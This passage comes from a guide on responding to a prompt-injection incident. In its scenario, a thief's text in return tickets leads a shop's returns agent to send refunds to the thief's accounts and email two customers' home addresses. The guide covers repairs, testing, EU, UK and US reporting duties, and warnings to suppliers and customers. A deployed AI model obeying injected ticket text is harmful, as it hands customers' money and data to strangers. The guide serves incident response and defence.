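The payment company cancels the three stolen refunds still in the batch, worth €240, and releases the legitimate ones. The other eight stolen refunds, worth €630, have already gone out. The shop asks the banks to return that money, but this may fail if the thief has withdrawn it. On Wednesday morning, the product owner decides to pay all 11 customers immediately, because the shop owes them their refunds whether or not it recovers the money.

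The shop corrects the 11 payment records one by one, using the log of tool calls, because restoring the whole database from a backup would also erase genuine orders and address changes. It cannot undo the disclosure of the two home addresses. If the thief had taken over accounts, the shop would also have to end every open session, since changing a password may not log out someone who is already logged in.

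The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends keeping earlier versions of an agent so an operator can return to one that behaved well. In this case, an earlier version would help only if it lacked the bank refund tool, because any version that has the tool and reads strangers' tickets could make the same mistake.

The developers repair the tool by adding a check in its code, so that it now accepts a bank account only if the customer entered it in a form after logging in and confirmed it by a code sent to their phone. They also restore the missing label on tickets and extend the shared-details rule to bank accounts. The two honest customers who typed their account numbers into tickets would now have to log in, which is a minor inconvenience.

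Repeating the attack is a poor test of this repair, because an attack that still works occasionally can fail in all 20 tries. The developers should also test the check without the model, by sending the tool a refund request with an account number taken from a ticket. The code has to refuse it every time. They should then repeat the attack through a real ticket, using both of the thief's wordings and several new ones, to look for other ways around the check.

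On Friday the security team agrees to reopen the tool. For the first two weeks, an employee approves each bank refund. The approval screen shows where the account number came from, because an €80 refund for returned €80 boots would otherwise look normal.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends reviewing the lessons from an incident within one to two weeks of resolving it, while NIST says that companies should often share lessons as soon as they identify them. The shop can do both, but the customer chatbot's developers need to know about the missing label on Wednesday, before the review, because their chatbot reads tickets from the same system.

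## Telling regulators, customers, suppliers and the public

When the security employee calls at 22:40 on Tuesday, the privacy officer has to work out whom the law requires the shop to tell. Incident-reporting laws seldom mention prompt injection. Whether a company must report usually depends on the harm, such as personal data reaching a stranger, and the kind of company, such as a bank or a software maker. The two home addresses emailed to the thief may create a legal deadline for the shop, but the €870 in stolen refunds probably doesn't.

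### Breaches of personal data

The main European law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under *Article 33 Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, the organisation that decides how personal data is used must report a breach to its data-protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The organisation doesn't have to report a breach that is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

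A change to personal data can be a breach, just as a leak can. If the seller's note gets the chatbot to replace the email address on a customer's account, that is a breach even if nobody reads the account. The EDPB's *Template for personal data breach notification* (2026), a draft form from the board that coordinates Europe's data-protection authorities, calls this an "integrity breach".

None of the form's 25 options for the type of incident is prompt injection. The shop could choose "Unauthorised data modification" or "Data exfiltration" and describe the attack in the free-text field. The form also asks whether data was disclosed. It has separate answers for when disclosure is "likely" but there is no evidence of it, and for when there is reasonable evidence that no disclosure happened. A shop without a log of its tool calls can rarely provide evidence that no disclosure happened. The EDPB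 took comments on the form until 5 August and will decide when authorities should start using it.

The company may report in stages, so it doesn't have to finish its investigation within 72 hours. It must also keep a record of every breach, including those it doesn't report.

*Article 34 Communication of a personal data breach to the data subject* requires the company to tell customers without undue delay if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. The company doesn't have to tell them if encryption made the data unreadable, or if later measures removed the high risk. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, it can make an equally effective public announcement instead.

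The UK kept these rules when it left the EU. Its version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) has the same 72-hour deadline, but the report goes to the Information Commissioner. A shop with customers in both places may have to report the same breach twice.

### Has the Digital Omnibus changed the deadlines?

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which would change the rules on reporting data breaches but hasn't done so yet. Companies would have to report a breach to the data-protection authority only if it was likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so (LexBlog, 2025). *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a slide presentation, notes that the EU's data-protection bodies supported both changes in February 2026.

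The member states' governments agreed on their position in October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that they kept the higher threshold and the 96-hour deadline. However, the European Parliament doesn't expect to settle its position until February 2027, and final negotiations can't begin before then. *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (Diario Sabemos, 2026) confirmed in November that no obligation had changed.

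The governments also want each country to have a single place to report incidents under several laws, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The Commission had proposed one portal for the whole EU. For now, a company covered by several laws has to check where to send each report.

### Rules for particular companies

The table summarises the main rules. NIS2 is the EU's general cybersecurity directive, DORA is the EU's law on the digital resilience of financial firms, and the SEC is the US securities regulator.

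| Rules | Who reports | Trigger | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR and UK GDPR | Organisations that decide how personal data is used | A breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Data-protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| NIS2 | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors | Significant incident | National response team or authority | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month later |
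| DORA | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Major technology incident | Financial supervisor | 4 hours after classifying it as major and normally within 24 hours of awareness; update 72 hours later; final report within another month |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products | Flaw that an attacker has exploited, or severe incident | National response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, then a final report |
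| AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident | Market surveillance authority | Usually 15 days, less for deaths and critical infrastructure |
| US state breach laws | Organisations holding listed types of personal data | Unauthorised access to that data or acquisition of it | Affected residents, and often the state's attorney general | Varies; 30 days for residents in California and New York |
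| SEC rule | Companies listed in the US | Material cyber incident | Investors, in a public filing | Four business days after deciding that it is material |

Of these, only the data-breach rules apply to almost every support chatbot. NIS2 excludes most small companies and many sectors, but it covers online marketplaces. A shoe shop that lets outside sellers trade on its website may therefore fall under NIS2 once it has 50 employees. The EU thresholds for reporting incidents at marketplaces include a direct loss above €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. A malicious compromise of customer data can be reportable even when the loss is small. NIS2 is a directive, so the shop has to check the national law that implements it.

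For banks, DORA replaces NIS2's reporting rules. An intrusion into a system behind a critical service can count as major even if the bank loses little money. It is debatable whether an attacker who only sends a payment description has gained "access" to the bank's systems. A bank should ask its supervisor about this before an incident, because the four-hour reporting deadline leaves too little time to settle the question.

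### When a shop counts as a software maker

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for devices and software sold in the EU. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. The final report on an exploited flaw is due 14 days after a fix becomes available, and the final report on a severe incident is due about a month after the notification, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. The online platform for these reports is running (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*).

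A chatbot that runs on the shop's website usually falls outside this law. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidance, explains that the law covers a product only if users receive it in a form they can run on their own systems, such as a download. Phone apps meet this condition, and DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) gives them as an example of a covered product.

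According to the law's preamble, quoted by OSADL (2025), an organisation for open-source software in industry, the law covers an online service as part of an app if the app needs the service and the app's maker developed it. The shop may therefore have reporting duties for its chatbot if customers use it through the shop's own app. It should get legal advice on this before an attack, because the first deadline is only 24 hours.

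The law defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one for which there is "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has abused it without the system owner's permission (quoted in Brombach, *CRA Reporting*, 2026). Reports of these vulnerabilities go to the authorities through a platform that protects confidentiality, according to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026). *CRA Reporting* wrongly describes the reports as public.

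### High-risk AI, US residents and investors

The EU's AI Act has its own rules on serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as AI that decides who gets a loan. A chatbot that answers questions about parcels isn't high-risk. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of fundamental-rights law. The organisation using the system, called the deployer, must tell the system's provider first and then the authorities.

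Much of this does not yet apply, even to high-risk systems. El Español's *El AI Act entra en una nueva fase* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed part of the high-risk rules. The law will take full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing.

US state laws list the types of data they protect. A name together with a social security number or card details usually counts, and a username with its password counts in many states. A home address alone usually doesn't. Which state's law applies generally depends on where the affected customers live, so a European shop may have to notify people in Ohio.

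The SEC's rule applies only to listed companies, and only if a reasonable investor would consider the incident important. A few wrongful refunds would not meet that test. A large-scale takeover of customer accounts might, because of the lost business and lawsuits.

### Three incidents under these rules

**Another customer's data.** The shop's returns agent emailed two home addresses to the thief. Under European guidance, a company is aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. The shop found the emails between 21:00 and 22:30 on Tuesday, but it had confirmed the first theft at about 20:20. The cautious choice is to count from the earlier time, which makes the report due by 20:20 on Friday.

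The privacy officer should report the breach, because a thief who knows what someone bought, when they returned it and where they live can write a convincing fake letter from the shop. It is less clear whether the risk is high enough to require notifying the two customers. It would be high for someone hiding from a violent former partner, and the shop can't know whether either customer is. It should phone them both, which would take very little time.

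If these customers lived in the US, the shop would probably not have to notify anyone under state breach laws. Under the Digital Omnibus, it might not have to report the breach to a European authority either.

Suppose a customer talks the chatbot into an €80 refund they aren't owed, and the money goes to their own card. Nobody's personal data has leaked or changed, so the shop has nothing to report under the GDPR. The loss is far below any threshold in NIS2. The shop may want to tell the police, and its contracts may require it to tell its payment company and insurer.

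The Cyber Resilience Act is the exception because its duty to report exploited flaws has no minimum loss. A shop could have to give a warning within 24 hours over an €80 refund obtained dishonestly, if the attack used a flaw in the shop's own app. A missing check on who may receive a refund could be such a flaw, but a customer's lie about a parcel is not.

Scale would also change the result. If one injected text caused a €100 refund on each of 10,000 accounts, the €1 million loss would make the incident significant under NIS2, assuming the shop is large enough for that law to apply.

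**A blocked attempt.** In the last case, a detector withholds the seller's note before the model reads it. No data or money is affected, and none of these laws requires a report. NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act allow voluntary reports of near misses.

The shop should first make sure that it blocked the whole attack. A permission check may have stopped the email address change only after the chatbot had sent the customer's details to a fake courier. The shop should also search for other notes from the same seller.

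### Telling the suppliers

The shop's suppliers can't see most of what happened. The model provider may only have a record of an ordinary request and a well-formed tool call, neither of which shows that the bank account belonged to a thief. If the shop doesn't tell its suppliers, the same injected text may work against their other customers' systems.

For the stolen refunds, the shop should send each supplier:

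- the time, with the time zone, and the supplier's own request numbers
- the versions of the model, system prompt and tools
- the trace, without customers' names and addresses
- the injected text in a separate file, clearly labelled as an attack
- the results of the repeated tests with and without the ticket
- what the shop has already changed

The test results make the report hard to dismiss as a single odd answer. The label on the file may stop a support employee from pasting the text into an AI assistant. The shop should also ask the suppliers to check whether other customers are affected.

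Under the GDPR, a supplier that handles personal data on the shop's behalf must also tell the shop about a breach without undue delay. European guidance generally treats the shop as aware of the breach only once the supplier has told it. The shop's 72 hours therefore don't start until then, but the affected customers remain at risk while the supplier delays.

The contract should therefore set a deadline in hours, perhaps 24. It should also promise an emergency contact at night, logs kept for a stated period, help with reports to authorities, and notice before the supplier changes the model. A small shop can't negotiate terms with a large model provider, but it can compare the standard terms before it buys, and it may have more influence over the smaller company that supplies its chatbot.

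Many incidents involve several faults, and the companies involved may each blame the others. The table divides the work for some common ones.

| Fault | Who should fix it | What the shop can do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| The refund tool accepts any bank account | The shop, or whoever wrote the tool | Switch off the tool |
| Ticket software drops the "written by an outsider" label | Ticket supplier | Treat every ticket as untrusted |
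| The chat window runs the chatbot's replies as code | Chatbot supplier | Turn off formatting and links in replies |
| The model follows injected text more often after an update | Model provider | Return to the earlier version, if it is still available |

The shop should repair its own code without waiting for the model provider, which may need months to train a more resistant model.

### What to tell affected customers

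Under Article 34, a notice must explain in clear and plain language what happened, the likely consequences, what the company has done and whom to contact. The shop could write this to the two customers whose addresses it disclosed:

> On 24 November someone tricked our returns software into emailing them your name and home address. Our records show that the email did not contain your password or card details. We have switched off the feature they used and reported the breach to the data-protection authority. The person who received the email could use your address to make a fake letter or message look real. We will not ask you for a password or a payment because of this breach. If you have questions, or if someone knowing your address could put you in danger, please call our privacy officer on the number in your order confirmation.

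This notice omits the term "prompt injection" because it would not help customers protect themselves, but it acknowledges that the shop's software sent the email. "We were the victim of a sophisticated attack" would give customers less information and would be false, because the attacker only typed a few sentences into a ticket.

If a thief has taken over an account, the notice should also list what the thief changed or could read, and explain how the owner can get back in. Customers whose refunds didn't reach them mainly want to know when they will get their money. These notices should leave out login links and, like the automatic notices of account changes, go to contact details from before the attack. If the log is incomplete, the shop should say that it can't tell whether anyone misused the data.

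### Does an injection deserve a CVE number?

Outside these legal duties, a company can choose to warn others. The oldest route is CVE, a public catalogue that gives each known software flaw its own number so that software makers, researchers and customers can be sure they are discussing the same one. Microsoft obtained a CVE number for the Copilot Studio flaw that Capsule Security found.

Some security specialists think injections don't belong in such a catalogue. A normal entry describes a fault in some versions of a product that a later version fixes. Every language model can be misled to some degree, so no version is free of the problem, and each new wording could become another entry. A catalogue number is also less useful for an online service, because the supplier fixes the service for everyone and customers have nothing to install.

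These objections apply to the model's general weakness, but much less to faults in the software around it. If an agent platform lets a stranger's form entry send customer data to any email address, that is a specific flaw its maker can remove. It should get a number, whatever words the attacker used. A flaw in the shop's own refund tool probably doesn't need one, because nobody else runs that tool. If the fault is in the ticket supplier's software, the shop should ask the supplier to request a number.

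### Incident databases

MITRE, a non-profit US research organisation, also maintains ATLAS, which describes types of attack on AI systems, including direct and indirect prompt injection, rather than flaws in particular products. If the shop labels its incidents with ATLAS's terms, other companies can compare them with their own. MITRE also runs a scheme for sharing anonymised AI incidents among its members.

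The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm, many of them from the news, and anyone can submit one for its editors to review. The shop might report the stolen refunds there after repairing the system, leaving out customers' names. An entry would help researchers who study how such systems fail, but it would come too late to stop the same thief.

The OECD's monitor is based on news articles and separates incidents, in which harm occurred, from hazards, in which harm could have occurred. It appears to have counted the researchers' tests of Copilot Studio and Agentforce as an incident, so its totals may overstate how often criminals succeed.

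The databases also miss many incidents, because companies have little reason to publicize a theft they aren't legally required to report, and journalists can't write about thefts they never hear of. A low count of customer-service injections is therefore weak evidence that they are rare.

### Warning others without helping attackers

Including the full text of an attack in a warning can be dangerous until every operator has fixed its tools, because any reader could reuse it. But other businesses can't use a warning as vague as "AI agents face new threats" to check their own systems.

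The shop can tell each party what it needs to know. The payment company needs the thief's account numbers immediately. The ticket supplier needs the full text and the missing label. Other shops need to know that someone is putting payment instructions in return tickets, and that they should check where their refund tools get account numbers. An industry group such as the Retail & Hospitality ISAC, whose members share security warnings privately, could pass this warning on the next morning.

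Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the national team that receives a report normally shares it at once with its counterparts in the countries where the product is available, but may delay doing so in exceptional circumstances for security reasons.

The shop can usually wait to publish its account of the incident until the suppliers have repaired the flaw. Waiting makes less sense if criminals are already sharing the method, as they did on Telegram for weeks before Meta noticed the Instagram takeovers. The shop should then publish the protective steps at once, even if the repair is unfinished, but withhold the wording of the attack.
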